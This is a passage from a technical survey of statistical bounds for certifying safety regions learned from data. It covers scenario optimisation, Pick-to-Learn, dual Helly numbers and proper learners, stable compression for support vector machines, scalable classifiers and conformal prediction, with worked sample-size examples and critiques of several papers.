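The proof first extends the problem so that exactly one group of d samples reproduces each decision. If m−d other samples are added to one such group, then by symmetry the group determines the decision for all m samples with probability 1/C(m, d). If that decision is bad, the remaining N−m samples all satisfy it with probability at most (1−ε)^(N−m). The union bound then sums over the C(N, d) possible groups.

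Setting m = d gives the earlier compression bound, and larger values of m improve it. For the arm's ordinary circle, m = 300 is best and reduces the requirement from 3,648 runs to 2,282. The Helly bound is still better, at 1,905 runs, because the problem is convex. Determining the circle centred on a tile corner may take up to seven positions, and Berger's bound cuts the requirement for that circle from 6,666 runs to 3,118.

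Berger also covers methods that discard samples by any rule. Discarding one position before drawing the ordinary circle raises the requirement to 3,185 runs. Calafiore's bound for the same case is 2,252 runs, but it assumes that the problem is non-degenerate and that the final circle excludes the discarded position.

### Pick-to-Learn

Most machine-learning algorithms lack the compression property. For example, a neural network trained on 1,000 samples usually changes a little if any one of them is missing. Pick-to-Learn is a wrapper that gives almost any training algorithm this property. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, by Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, describes it as a loop.

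1. Start with an initial region chosen without the samples, and an empty training list.
2. Test the current region on every sample that is not on the list. If it makes no errors, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the sample with the worst error to the list.
4. Train on the list, replace the region with the result, and return to step 2.

If we run the loop again on the final list alone, it picks the same samples in the same order, because each was the worst available sample when the loop first picked it. The list therefore reproduces the region. The training algorithm must return the same region whenever it receives the same list, so any random seed must be fixed beforehand.

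If the final region errs on a new case, including that case in the training sample would have changed the list. The wait-and-judge equation, with s set to the length of the list, bounds the probability of such a change and therefore the risk. The bound holds even if the region is wrong on some samples on the list, since it already counts all of them.

For the arm, the loop adds the position furthest outside the current circle to its list, then draws the smallest circle around the listed positions. It ends with the same circle the engineer would have drawn around all N positions, but it may pick more than two or three positions on the way. With five picks out of 1,905 runs, the risk bound is 1.53%.

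Paccagnan and colleagues test the wrapper on the Duffing oscillator, a standard model of a driven nonlinear spring. The task is to learn a region that will contain the oscillator's state at time 100 when its initial state is random. They use 2,000 simulated runs, 200 of which only initialise the loop, and set δ = 0.01. For comparison, they train the same kind of region on part of the data and use the rest either as a test set or for conformal prediction, which adjusts a threshold on held-out samples. They repeat the experiment 2,000 times and measure each region's true risk on 500,000 further runs.

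| Method | Average area | Average true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 0.362 | 0.7% |
| Conformal prediction | 0.410 | 2.3% |
| Test set | 0.405 | 2.7% |

The average risk bound for Pick-to-Learn was 3.4%, and the settings for the two other methods were chosen to give similar or lower bounds. Each of those methods was also run with nine ways of splitting the data, and the best result was kept without adjusting the bound for the extra attempts. Pick-to-Learn still produced a region about 11% smaller with less than a third of the risk.

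Its bound, however, was almost five times its true risk. A bound of 3.4% corresponds to about 37 picks from the 1,800 remaining samples, and even that fraction, 2%, is nearly three times the true risk. One reason may be that the list keeps early picks even if later training would have covered them. The length of the list therefore gives an upper limit on the risk but not a good estimate of it. The comparison covers only one simulated system.

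### Neural safety certificates

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2026), in *Data-driven certificate synthesis*, use a related method to train neural networks as safety certificates, with a whole trajectory as each sample. Their certificate is a function that is at most zero on every starting state and positive on every unsafe state. Along a safe trajectory, it must rise too slowly to reach the values it takes on unsafe states before the time limit.

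The training algorithm keeps a short list of samples and updates the network's weights using the one with the largest loss. When another sample has at least as large a loss and would push the weights in a conflicting direction, the algorithm adds it to the list. If training ends with some conditions still unmet, a second procedure discards the samples on the list and trains again on the rest. All discarded samples count towards s.

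With 1,000 trajectories and δ = 10^-5, a network with 51 parameters certified a two-variable system with an average risk bound of 5.2%. For an eight-variable system, a network with 211 parameters achieved an average bound of 1.9%. The second problem was easier despite its size because its certificate did not require slowly discarding samples. The bound depends on how many samples the training uses, not directly on the number of weights or state variables.

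The bound was much looser for a system in which some trajectories do enter the unsafe set. It averaged 38.8%, although only about 1.1% of new trajectories were unsafe. Checking the sampled trajectories directly, without learning a certificate, gave a bound of 4.2% and took about three seconds, compared with about five hours for training. Direct checks also gave a tighter bound, 1.8%, for the two safe systems. Learning a certificate makes sense mainly if an engineer needs the function itself, for example to design a controller later.

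Rickard and colleagues also compare their method with one that uses a known limit on how quickly the system can change. For a model of an electric motor, that method needed 257,149 samples to certify with 99% confidence that every trajectory is safe. Their own method used 1,000 samples for a weaker guarantee, which allows a 1% risk at the same confidence.

### Several requirements at once

Suppose a workshop has 25 robot arms, each with its own circle learned from 1,500 recorded runs of that arm, and each circle is determined by two of the recorded positions. The joint risk is the chance that at least one arm leaves its circle in the next round. The simplest way to bound it is to bound each arm's risk separately and add the 25 bounds. With δ = 10^-7 for the whole workshop, this gives a joint risk bound of 47.4%.

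*Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Falsone and colleagues, 2026) bounds all the risks together, which reduces the figure to 6.99%. Adding separate bounds allows for all 25 risks being close to their upper limits at the same time. That would require 25 misleading data sets, which is extremely unlikely when the sets are independent, and the joint bound excludes most such combinations.

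The advantage grows with the number of requirements. With 60 requirements, 1,500 samples for each and one support sample per requirement, the separate bounds add up to a useless 106%, while the collective bound is 7.93%. The method also covers requirements that restrict a single shared decision, as when several agents must agree on one plan. It still assumes non-degeneracy, although Garatti and colleagues expect that later work can remove this assumption.

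### Counting support samples by computer

Scen-Opt is open-source software that does these calculations for linear, quadratic and semidefinite programs, three common types of convex optimisation problem. It solves the user's problem, finds the support samples, and reports the upper and lower bounds on the risk.

To find them, it first uses the solution's dual values, which indicate which constraints influence the optimum. It then solves the program again with only those constraints and tries removing them one by one. If removing a constraint that the solution only just satisfies leaves the optimum unchanged, it warns that the program is degenerate and withholds the lower limit. This happened in two of the twelve benchmarks. The upper limit is still valid, even if the search fails to find the smallest possible group.

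The benchmark results also depend heavily on the problem. The robot-navigation problem had one support sample out of 500. A power-dispatch problem with a similar number of variables, 120, had 34 out of 150, and its risk could lie between 7.9% and 45.0%. Wooding and colleagues' program lets users compare results from several settings of a design, then multiplies δ by the number of settings tried.

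### Choosing N before the result is known

An engineer who must promise a risk of at most 1% can't calculate the required number of samples from a wait-and-judge bound, because s is unknown until training ends. Campi and colleagues accept this drawback in order to cover problems for which no useful limit on s exists. In their control example, repeated experiments with 1,000 samples gave bounds between 3.9% and 5.9%.

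If a limit on s is known, the engineer can insert it into the formula and solve for N. Garatti and colleagues do this for several requirements at once, using a limit on the total number of support samples. The resulting N is large enough for the worst case, so the engineer doesn't save any samples when s turns out to be small.

Another option is to collect samples in stages and stop when the bound is low enough. The engineer must then divide δ among the looks at the data, as in repeated testing of a region fixed in advance. With up to four planned looks at the arm's record and δ divided equally, a circle that rests on two positions needs 2,394 runs for a 1% bound instead of 2,235. The engineer can fix the number of looks beforehand, but not the number of runs after which the bound will be low enough to stop.

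## The dual Helly number: when a classifier must come from a fixed class

A learner is proper if the rule it returns always belongs to the class it is learning, and improper if it may return any rule. An engineer who must paint a circle needs a proper learner for discs. A manufacturer whose safety chip can only compare one weighted sum of sensor readings with a threshold needs a proper learner for half-spaces. Chase and Mehalel (2026), in *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*, give more general reasons for requiring a proper learner. The class may list the feasible decisions, so a rule outside it has no meaningful implementation, or engineers may have chosen the class because people can interpret its rules.

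Requiring the classifier to come from a fixed class can increase the number of samples needed. Hanneke's majority vote reaches the best possible order, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, but it is improper, meaning that the resulting classifier may lie outside the class. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, report that a vote among only three classifiers that fit their samples reaches the same order. A chip that can store three half-spaces and count votes could use this method, but a chip with room for only one needs a proper learner, which always returns a classifier from the class. *Majority-of-Three* (2024) notes that proper learners in general do not reach the optimal rate. The dual Helly number determines the classes for which they can.

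### Labelled points that no classifier fits

The dual Helly number of a class of classifiers is the smallest number k such that every set of labelled points that no classifier in the class fits has a subset of at most k points that none of them fits either. Kane, Livni, Moran and Yehudayoff introduced it in 2019 as the "coVC dimension", to study learning from data spread over several places. Bousquet and colleagues then applied it to sample sizes.

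This is a Helly number in the dual space, where points and classifiers swap roles. Each classifier becomes a point, and each labelled sample becomes the set of classifiers that give the sample its label. Some classifier fits all the samples if and only if these sets have a point in common, and k is the size of the groups of sets one has to check to find out whether they do.

For half-spaces, the number follows from Helly's original theorem. A half-space in n dimensions has n weights and a threshold, so the dual space has n + 1 dimensions. Each labelled sample imposes one linear inequality on the weights and the threshold, so the values that satisfy it form a convex set. If finitely many such sets have no common point, some n + 2 of them have none, so k is at most n + 2. In the plane this limit is four, and three would be too few. If the corners of a triangle are labelled "inside" and a point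 in its middle "outside", no half-plane fits all four labels, but for any three of them there is a half-plane that fits.

Discs in the plane also have k = 4. The condition that a point lies in a disc can be written as a linear inequality in three numbers that describe the disc, so Helly's theorem again gives four, and the same triangle shows that three are too few.

The dual Helly number k is easy to confuse with the Helly dimension ζ, but it is a property of a class of classifiers rather than of an optimisation problem, and it does not depend on an objective or a distribution. The problem of finding the smallest circle around the arm's positions has ζ = 3, while the class of all discs has k = 4 whatever the engineer minimises.

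The dual Helly number also limits how many samples are needed to prove a verdict. Suppose every half-plane that fits the samples declares a new case unsafe. Then no half-plane fits the samples together with the new case labelled "safe", so there must be four of these points that no half-plane fits. One of the four is the new case, so at most three samples are needed to prove the verdict, for example three unsafe cases that form a triangle around the new case. *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) studies short certificates of this kind.

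### A chip that must block one mode

Suppose a machine has 100 operating modes and its safety chip stores the number of one mode to block. The chip always stores some number, so the class consists of 100 rules, each of which labels one mode unsafe and the other 99 safe. The class has VC dimension 1, because no rule labels two modes unsafe. Its dual Helly number is 100, because no rule fits the labelling in which all 100 modes are safe, but if we leave out any one mode, the rule that blocks it fits the other 99.

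Bousquet and colleagues call an unfittable set a hollow star set if changing any single label makes it fittable. The 100 "safe" labels form such a set. In a finite class, k is the size of the largest hollow star set, because an unfittable set that becomes fittable whichever point is removed must be a hollow star set. A classifier that fits the remaining points must give the removed point the opposite label, since otherwise it would fit the whole set. Changing that point's label therefore makes the set fittable.

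Adding the single rule "all modes are safe" lowers k from 100 to 2. The only remaining obstacles are two different modes labelled unsafe, or one mode labelled both safe and unsafe.

If the class lacks the rule "all safe", the learner can need many more samples. Suppose one mode is unsafe but never occurs in operation, and the other 99 occur equally often. Every sample then shows a safe mode. A chip that blocks the wrong mode errs on 1/99 of all cases, or 1.01%. This exceeds ε = 1%, so the learner has to identify the unsafe mode by elimination, and while several modes are unseen, it can only guess among them. To reach 95% confidence whichever mode is unsafe, every proper learner needs at least 677 samples. The learner that answers "all safe" until it meets an unsafe case needs only 299, as in the earlier example with 100 situations, but it is improper here because its answer is not in the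 class.

This is the coupon collector's problem, named after people who buy packets until they own every picture in a series. The last pictures take the longest to find. Seeing all 99 safe modes takes about 513 samples on average, including 99 to find the last one. With a million modes and ε just below one in a million, the proper learner needs about 16.1 million samples and the improper one about 3.0 million. The ratio grows in proportion to ln k.

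Proofs also become long in this class. If no sample shows the unsafe mode, proving which mode is unsafe takes 99 samples, one for each of the other modes. If one sample may be mislabeled, a formula in *Proofs as Explanations* gives 198, two for each of the other modes.

Proper learners also make more mistakes on this class when the cases are not random. Chase and Mehalel study a game in which an adversary chooses the cases and the learner must commit to a rule before seeing each one. Suppose the adversary shows 99 safe modes in turn, and a proper learner chooses which mode to label unsafe at random from those not yet known to be safe. It makes about 4.2 mistakes on average, while the learner that starts with "all safe" makes at most one, however long the game lasts. Chase and Mehalel prove that over T rounds, requiring a proper learner increases the number of mistakes by at most a factor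 of order ln T, and that the increase is this large for some classes.

### When a proper learner can match the best rate

Bousquet and colleagues prove that, under general conditions, some proper learner achieves a sample size proportional to 1/ε, without an extra ln(1/ε) factor, if and only if k is finite. The table gives their bounds without constant factors.

| Learner | Sufficient samples | Necessary samples |
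|---|---|---|
| Best improper learner | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε |
| Best proper learner | k²(d ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε | (d + ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε, if ε ≤ 1/k |
| Support vector machine with n inputs | (n + ln(1/δ))/ε | (n + ln(1/δ))/ε |

The general conditions concern infinite sets of points. Suppose the class consists of half-planes that include their boundary lines, and we label the points strictly within one half-plane "inside" and all others, including those on its boundary, "outside". No half-plane in the class fits all of these labels, but for any finite set of them, some half-plane in the class does. Under its literal definition, k is then infinite. The paper therefore states its bounds with two variants of k that give n + 2 for half-spaces. In its examples, adding the missing limit cases to the class makes k and both variants agree.

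The learner behind the upper bound trains k + 1 classifiers from the class on overlapping parts of the data and takes their majority vote. Because the vote may lie outside the class, the learner replaces it with a classifier from the class that agrees with the vote at every point where at most one voter dissents. Such a classifier exists if the class can fit the vote's labels on every set of k or fewer of those points. It can, because each point has at most one dissenter, so at least one of the k + 1 voters agrees with the vote on the whole set.

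The final classifier can be wrong only where at least two voters are wrong. The proof bounds the probability that both voters in a pair are wrong, then adds these bounds over all k(k+1)/2 pairs, which produces the factor k².

The lower bound applies the coupon argument to a hollow star set of size k. If the class has arbitrarily large hollow star sets, the same argument brings back the factor ln(1/ε) for arbitrarily small ε. Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes*, used such classes to refute a conjecture that the information a proper learner's output reveals about its training samples can always be limited to an amount that depends only on d. A learner that met this limit would have needed fewer samples than the lower bound allows.

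The upper and lower bounds are still far apart, because the upper bound has a factor of k² while the lower one only adds ln k. For the 100-mode chip, k² is 10,000 and ln k is 4.6. Bousquet and colleagues construct classes in which the logarithm multiplies the whole VC dimension, so the lower bound is too low for some classes. The upper bound is probably too high, because adding up all pairs of voters is crude.

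The theorem is therefore of little use for choosing N, although it does show which classes allow the better rate. Even without constants, its upper bound for half-planes can be lower than the ordinary VC bound only when ε is below 4^-16, or about 2 × 10^-10. With the constant from the proof, 2^17, the theorem's bound requires about 3.8 billion samples for ε = 1% and δ = 10^-6, compared with 20,042 from the VC formula.

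### Support vector machines and stable compression

For half-spaces, a standard method, the support vector machine, achieves the best rate with small constants. It chooses, from the half-spaces that separate the samples without error, the one whose boundary is furthest from the nearest sample. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that its average risk is at most (n+1)/(N+1), and in 1974 they asked whether a bound of the same quality holds with high confidence. Bousquet and colleagues proved in 2020 that it does, by showing that a sample size of the order n/ε + (1/ε) ln(1/δ) is enough.

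Whether the risk includes the extra logarithm can depend on which half-space is chosen. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, prove that in two or more dimensions, for some distributions, there is a substantial chance that some half-space fits all N samples and yet has a risk of the order (n/N) ln(N/n).

They also found an exception for half-planes whose boundary must pass through a fixed point. A wrong half-plane then differs from the true one only by a clockwise or anticlockwise turn. A larger turn misclassifies everything that a smaller turn in the same direction does, so it is enough to rule out one critical turn in each direction. The probability that some half-plane fits the samples and has a risk above ε is therefore at most 2(1−ε)^N. For ε = 1% and δ = 10^-6, this bound requires 1,444 samples, only 69 more than a region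 fixed in advance requires.

The proof for support vector machines uses a stronger form of compression. A compression scheme is stable if deleting unselected samples never changes its selection. A support vector machine in n dimensions has a stable scheme that selects at most ℓ = n + 1 samples. The proof for the plane, where ℓ = 3, goes as follows.

1. Divide the samples into six blocks of equal size, without looking at them. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six blocks.
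2. For each choice, train on the three chosen blocks and test on the other three. A classifier with a risk above ε passes its test with probability at most (1−ε)^(N/2), so the probability that any of the 20 is bad and passes is at most 20(1−ε)^(N/2).
3. The three samples selected from the full data lie in at most three blocks, so one of the 20 choices contains them all. Deleting the other blocks doesn't change the selection, so training on that choice gives the same half-plane as training on everything.
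4. That half-plane makes no errors on the full data and therefore passes its test. The bound from step 2 applies to it.

For ε = 1% and δ = 10^-6, this takes 3,348 samples. The ordinary compression bound adds up all groups of three samples, whose number grows with N, and takes 3,648. With more inputs the difference is larger. The general form of the stable bound is

risk < (2/(N−2ℓ)) (ℓ ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

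For 100 inputs it requires about 31,000 samples, compared with about 78,000 for ordinary compression and 426,000 for the VC formula.

The Helly bound gives even smaller sample sizes. On separable data, a support vector machine solves a convex program with n + 1 variables and one constraint per sample. If the program is non-degenerate, 1,905 samples are enough in the plane, and Calafiore's explicit formula gives 22,764 for 100 inputs. Stable compression doesn't require non-degeneracy and also covers methods that don't solve a convex program.

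One such method is a proper learner that achieves the best rate, though the dual Helly number does not explain why. Suppose the modes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on forever, and the chip must again block exactly one. The paper's upper bound does not give a useful rate for this class, because one of the two variants of k is infinite. The learner blocks the unsafe mode if it appears in a sample, and otherwise blocks the mode just after the highest number seen. A single sample determines its answer, and deleting any other sample leaves that answer unchanged. Bousquet and colleagues ask whether the size of the largest finite hollow star set, which is 2 here, determines the best proper rate in every class.

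A wide gap between the two labels can make the number of inputs irrelevant. In *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020) prove that the risk of a support vector machine is at most of the order (r²/γ² + ln(1/δ))/N, where γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest sample and r is the largest distance of any sample from the origin. The required N grows with 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in Lauer's margin bound, but the result requires separable samples.

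### Labels with errors

All the half-space bounds above assume that some half-space labels every case correctly. If safe and unsafe cases overlap, or a faulty sensor mislabels some of them, there may be no half-space that separates the samples. The form of support vector machine described above then has no solution.

Hanneke and Kontorovich extend stable compression to classifiers that make errors on their own samples. With confidence 1−δ, the observed error rate and the risk differ by at most

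√(4(ℓ ln 4 + ln(4/δ))/(N−2ℓ)).

The formula again lacks the extra logarithm, but it requires about 774,000 samples for ℓ = 3, δ = 10^-6 and a difference of one percentage point. The VC bound requires fewer, 603,691, for the same accuracy and a class with d = 3. The result also doesn't show how close the classifier comes to the best one in the class.

Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, address that question. Let τ be the risk of the best classifier in the class. They prove that for some classes every proper learner can end up with a risk above τ by an amount of the order

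√(τ d ln(1/τ)/N),

while an improper learner avoids the factor ln(1/τ) unless τ is very small. At τ = 1%, this factor multiplies the required sample size by about 4.6. Their hard classes are larger versions of the 100-mode chip. Each rule declares exactly d out of roughly d/τ situations unsafe, although in truth all of them are safe. Earlier proofs of lower bounds used the same classes. The result covers only them, so it doesn't settle whether half-spaces carry the same cost.

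For improper learners, Mathiasen and colleagues closed the remaining gap in August 2026 with a method that is optimal at every noise level, up to a constant of 2 × 10^8. With d = 3, ε = 1% and δ = 10^-6, their formula gives a sample size of about 414 billion, even if the labels contain no errors. The method generally returns a classifier outside the class, so a chip that stores a single half-space couldn't run it.

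## Calibrating a safety region on separate samples

Most of the bounds so far for learned regions grow with the variety of regions that the samples could have produced. An engineer can avoid this growth by training a model, however complex, on one part of the data and using the other part, the calibration set, only to set one threshold.

Suppose the engineer trains a neural network on some of the arm's earlier runs to score each point on the floor by how unusual it would be to find the hand there. The keep-clear zone contains every point that scores at or below a threshold. The engineer then records 1,375 new runs and sets the threshold to the highest score among them. That many runs is enough for ε = 1% and δ = 10^-6, whether the network has ten weights or a trillion. The crude VC count for a trillion weights was about 1.1 quadrillion samples.

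The training runs are in addition to the calibration runs. A circle with a fixed centre needs 530 fewer runs than the smallest circle, so the split saves no runs if the engineer needs 530 or more earlier runs to learn the centre. Poor training makes the zone larger than necessary but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

### Scalable classifiers

Carlevaro and colleagues apply this idea to regions of cases declared safe. Their scalable classifiers have a tuning parameter ρ and declare a case x safe if f(x, ρ) is negative. The function f must increase continuously with ρ, from negative to positive values. Raising ρ can then only remove cases from the region, and each case x leaves at exactly one threshold, ρ(x).

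Any classifier with a numerical output can be made scalable by adding ρ to that output. Raising ρ moves the boundary of a linear classifier towards the safe side. If the classifier encloses the safe cases in a ball, raising ρ shrinks the ball.

The engineer trains the classifier, chooses a whole number r, and then calibrates as follows.

1. Draw N new i.i.d. cases with known labels.
2. Compute the threshold ρ(x) of every unsafe case among them.
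3. Sort these thresholds from highest to lowest and set ρ to the r-th. If there are fewer than r unsafe cases, declare every case safe.

At most r−1 unsafe calibration cases then lie strictly inside the region. The theorem states that if

B(N, ε, r−1) ≤ δ,

then with confidence 1−δ the probability that a new case is both unsafe and inside the region is at most ε. This is the joint risk, not the conditional one.

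The proof uses order statistics, which are the values of a sample sorted by size. Each unsafe case gets its threshold as a score, and each safe case gets a score below all of these. The classifier doesn't depend on the calibration set, so the N scores are i.i.d. Let t be the score that a new case exceeds with probability exactly ε. The region's risk is above ε only if the engineer's ρ is below t, which means that fewer than r of the N scores exceed t. Each score exceeds t independently with probability ε, so the probability that fewer than r do is B(N, ε, r−1). If ties between scores rule out an exact t, the same argument shows that B(N, ε, r−1) is an upper limit.

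The proof only needs to consider the region with a risk of exactly ε. The regions are nested, so a calibration set that exposes this region also exposes every larger one. The bound therefore does not depend on the complexity of the classifier.

### Choosing r and the classifier

With r = 1, ε = 1% and δ = 10^-6, the theorem requires N = 1,375. The region then excludes every unsafe calibration case, so a single odd case can shrink it severely. It is also much safer than necessary, because its average risk over all possible calibration sets is at most r/(N+1), or 0.07%.

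A larger r allows a larger region but requires more cases. Carlevaro and colleagues give an explicit formula for r = εN/2, rounded up:

N ≥ (7.47/ε) ln(1/δ).

This gives about 10,320 cases and r = 52, for an average risk of up to 0.5%. The formula is conservative because the binomial condition itself allows r = 59 for the same number of cases.

One example in the 2023 preprint uses 7,261 calibration cases for the same ε and δ, which doesn't match the formula, although a later example with ε = 5% correctly uses 2,064. The discrepancy has little practical effect. With 7,261 cases, half of εN rounds up to r = 37, which gives a binomial tail of 1.37 × 10^-6, slightly above the intended δ. Lowering r to 36 satisfies the condition.

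If the engineer compares m trained classifiers calibrated on the same cases, the union bound requires mB(N, ε, r−1) ≤ δ. In one example, Carlevaro and colleagues try 27 combinations of training settings and choose the region that contains the largest number of safe calibration cases. With r = 1, choosing among 27 classifiers raises the required number of cases from 1,375 to 1,703. With N = 10,320 and r = 52, no extra cases are needed, because the binomial tail is about 8 × 10^-9 and 27 times that is still below 10^-6.

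The union bound also lets an engineer list safe regions in a neural network's input space. The engineer divides the space into boxes and draws random inputs from each one. A box counts as safe if none of its sampled inputs leads to an unsafe output, and the engineer can split the other boxes and test the parts with new inputs. If the engineer limits the search to a thousand boxes, 2,062 inputs per box are enough to show, with confidence 1−10^-6, that every box on the list is at least 99% safe. If the inputs are drawn uniformly from each box, the 99% refers to volume, and the inputs that occur in operation may be concentrated in the remaining 1%.

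### The platooning experiment

For their columns of braking vehicles, Carlevaro and colleagues simulated 20,000 cases with initial speeds of 10 to 90 km/h and gaps of 4 to 9 metres. They trained on 3,000 cases and calibrated on 10,320 for a risk level ε of 1%, 2,064 for 5% and 1,032 for 10%. They used a support vector machine, a classifier that encloses the safe cases in a ball, and logistic regression, each with nine combinations of settings. The table shows the range of collision rates on test data and, in brackets, how many of the nine regions had a rate above ε.

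| ε | Support vector machine | Enclosing ball | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1–4% (4) | 1–2% (2) | 2% (9) |
| 5% | 4–8% (4) | 5–6% (3) | 0–3% (0) |
| 10% | 9–16% (4) | 9–11% (2) | 6–10% (0) |

Of the 81 rates, 28 are above ε. Bad luck in drawing the calibration set can't explain this, since δ is 10^-6 and the true risks should average about half of ε.

The figures fit better as the share of accepted cases that end in a collision, although the paper labels them as joint probabilities. At ε = 5%, for example, one of the enclosing-ball regions contained 886 collision-free calibration cases. With r = 52, it could also contain up to 51 collisions, which would be 5.4% of the accepted cases but only 2.5% of all calibration cases. The paper's table gives 5%. If this reading is right, the experiment is consistent with the theorem, but the paper reports a quantity that the theorem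 doesn't bound.

The regions also differed in size. At ε = 1%, the logistic regression region contained about 5,370 collision-free calibration cases, while the best support vector machine region contained 2,361.

When unsafe cases are rare, the method may classify every case as safe. Suppose 0.4% of all cases are unsafe. A calibration set of 10,320 then contains about 41 unsafe cases, usually fewer than r = 52, so the region includes every possible case. Its joint risk of 0.4% is within the limit, but it excludes no unsafe cases. The engineer could instead calibrate on unsafe cases alone. With 1,375 of these and r = 1, the region includes at most 1% of unsafe cases, with the same confidence. Collecting that many unsafe cases by random sampling would take about 344,000 draws.

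### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vovk and others have developed since the late 1990s, is closely related. It turns the output of any model into a set that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use in autonomous systems.

The engineer chooses an error rate α and a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a case fits the model's prediction. The threshold is the p-th smallest of N calibration scores, where p is (N+1)(1−α) rounded up. If the calibration scores and the score of a new case are exchangeable, the new score is at most the threshold with probability at least 1−α. When there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any of the N+1 ranks. It is within the threshold when it is among the p lowest, which has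 probability p/(N+1), and this is at least 1−α because p was rounded up.

For the arm and α = 1%, this takes only 99 runs. The engineer takes the highest of 99 scores as the threshold, and the next run exceeds it with probability 1/100. However, this probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. For 37% of these sets, the resulting zone has a risk above 1%.

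*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) points out that an average guarantee can reassure individual users, who rarely encounter several failures, but is less reassuring to a company with a large fleet. If every vehicle uses the same calibrated threshold, an unlucky calibration set affects all of them.

Vovk showed in 2012 that conformal prediction also has a guarantee with two levels of probability, often called training-conditional. Let l be (N+1)α rounded down. The probability of drawing a calibration set for which the risk exceeds ε is at most

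B(N, ε, l−1).

This is the condition for scalable classifiers with r = l, so the engineer has to choose α below the risk level. With 10,320 calibration cases, α = 1% gives a nearly even chance that the risk exceeds 1%, while α = 0.504% gives r = 52 and more than enough confidence for δ = 10^-6.

Some papers use a simpler inequality that needs far more samples. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) keeps one calibration set fixed while the controller operates, so it needs a guarantee for that particular set. It sets α below the permitted risk by a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), which comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For a permitted risk of 1% and δ = 10^-6, this margin exceeds the permitted risk unless N is at least 69,078, whereas the binomial condition can be met with 1,375 samples.

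A calibration sample can also be an entire run. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026), each run contributes one score, and the resulting sets contain a new run at every time step with probability at least 1−α. The number of calibration runs doesn't depend on their length. With a certificate that covers one step at a time, the risk per step had to fall to about 0.001% to keep a system safe for a thousand steps with 99% probability. Calibrating on whole thousand-step runs takes 1,375 runs to reach the same 99%. The guarantee covers only runs of that length, under the policy that produced the data.

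### Neural reachable tubes

A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which a system will run into an obstacle within a time limit, no matter how it is steered. Computing the tube exactly on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five state variables, so researchers train neural networks to approximate it. The states outside a learned tube form a candidate safe set, which may include unsafe states.

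Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N random states from the candidate set, simulate the learned controller from each, and count the k failures. They certify a risk of at most ε if

B(N, ε, k) ≤ δ.

All the states come from the candidate set, so this bounds the share of that set that is unsafe.

Lin and Bansal give an example in which three cars, with nine state variables in total, try to avoid each other. For δ = 10^-16, Lin and Bansal run 3,684,118 simulations, the fewest that can certify a risk of 0.001% if all of them succeed. Accepting some failures lowers certified safety from 99.999% to 99.974% but makes the certified set 45% larger.

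They derive the formula in two ways, from scenario optimisation with discarded samples and from training-conditional conformal prediction. In the conformal derivation, they set α = (k+1)/(N+1), where k is the number of failures they have just counted.

### The objection from Delft

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that this reasoning is incorrect. Vovk's theorem requires the user to choose α and ε before seeing the calibration set, but the user only learns k afterwards. They also object that conformal prediction guarantees something different from a failure rate. When the score only records whether a run was safe, the method predicts one of two sets, "safe" or "safe or unsafe", and the second is always correct but uninformative.

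Coppola and Mazo give an example with two calibration samples. With a suitable α, the method predicts "safe" unless both samples are unsafe, in which case it predicts "safe or unsafe". For a permitted error of 90%, the theorem guarantees that the error stays within that limit for at least 81% of calibration sets. Suppose the true failure rate is 95%. Both samples are then unsafe about 90% of the time, and the guarantee holds because the method predicts "safe or unsafe", which can't be wrong. When it predicts "safe", it is wrong in 95% of new cases. They conclude that someone who sees one safe and one unsafe sample can't use the theorem to claim a failure rate of at most 90% with 81% confidence.

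The objection about choosing α afterwards is right, and it also applies to the scenario derivation, where the number of discarded samples must be fixed in advance. The two-sample example is less convincing. A tester could decide beforehand to claim that the unsafe rate is at most 90% if no more than one of the two samples is unsafe, and to claim nothing otherwise. If the true rate is above 90%, this tester makes a false claim less than 19% of the time, which is what 81% confidence means. This is the ordinary test of a fixed region with m = 1 allowed error.

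Lin and Bansal's formula is also valid, and neither of their derivations is needed to show it. The formula is the one-sided version of a confidence interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, and Coppola and Mazo recommend such intervals. The bound is too low only if the observed k is so small that a region with the true risk would produce k or fewer failures with probability below δ. That happens with probability at most δ, even though k comes from the data. The candidate set must be fixed before the simulations. If the engineer tries several candidates, each adds up to δ to the total probability of error, but when δ is 10^-16, the total for a million candidates is still below 10^-9.

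The error does change the result in *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (2025), by Tayal, Singh and colleagues, including Bansal. They set α to the observed failure rate k/N, so their binomial sum stops at k−1 instead of k. With one failure in 1,375 runs, this rule would certify a risk of 1% at δ = 10^-6, but a valid test needs 1,661 runs. With no failures, the sum has no terms, and the rule as written certifies any risk level, however small, after a single run.

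In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) agree that the observed count can't define the conformal error rate. They repair the argument with a union bound, giving each of the N+1 possible counts an equal share of δ. The repaired bound is always weaker than the bound from an ordinary test on the same samples. For a learned region of the Duffing oscillator and δ = 10^-9, 1,500 test runs gave an average risk bound of 2.26% with the ordinary test and 2.80% with the repaired conformal bound. With 15,000 runs, the bounds were 0.73% and 0.84%.

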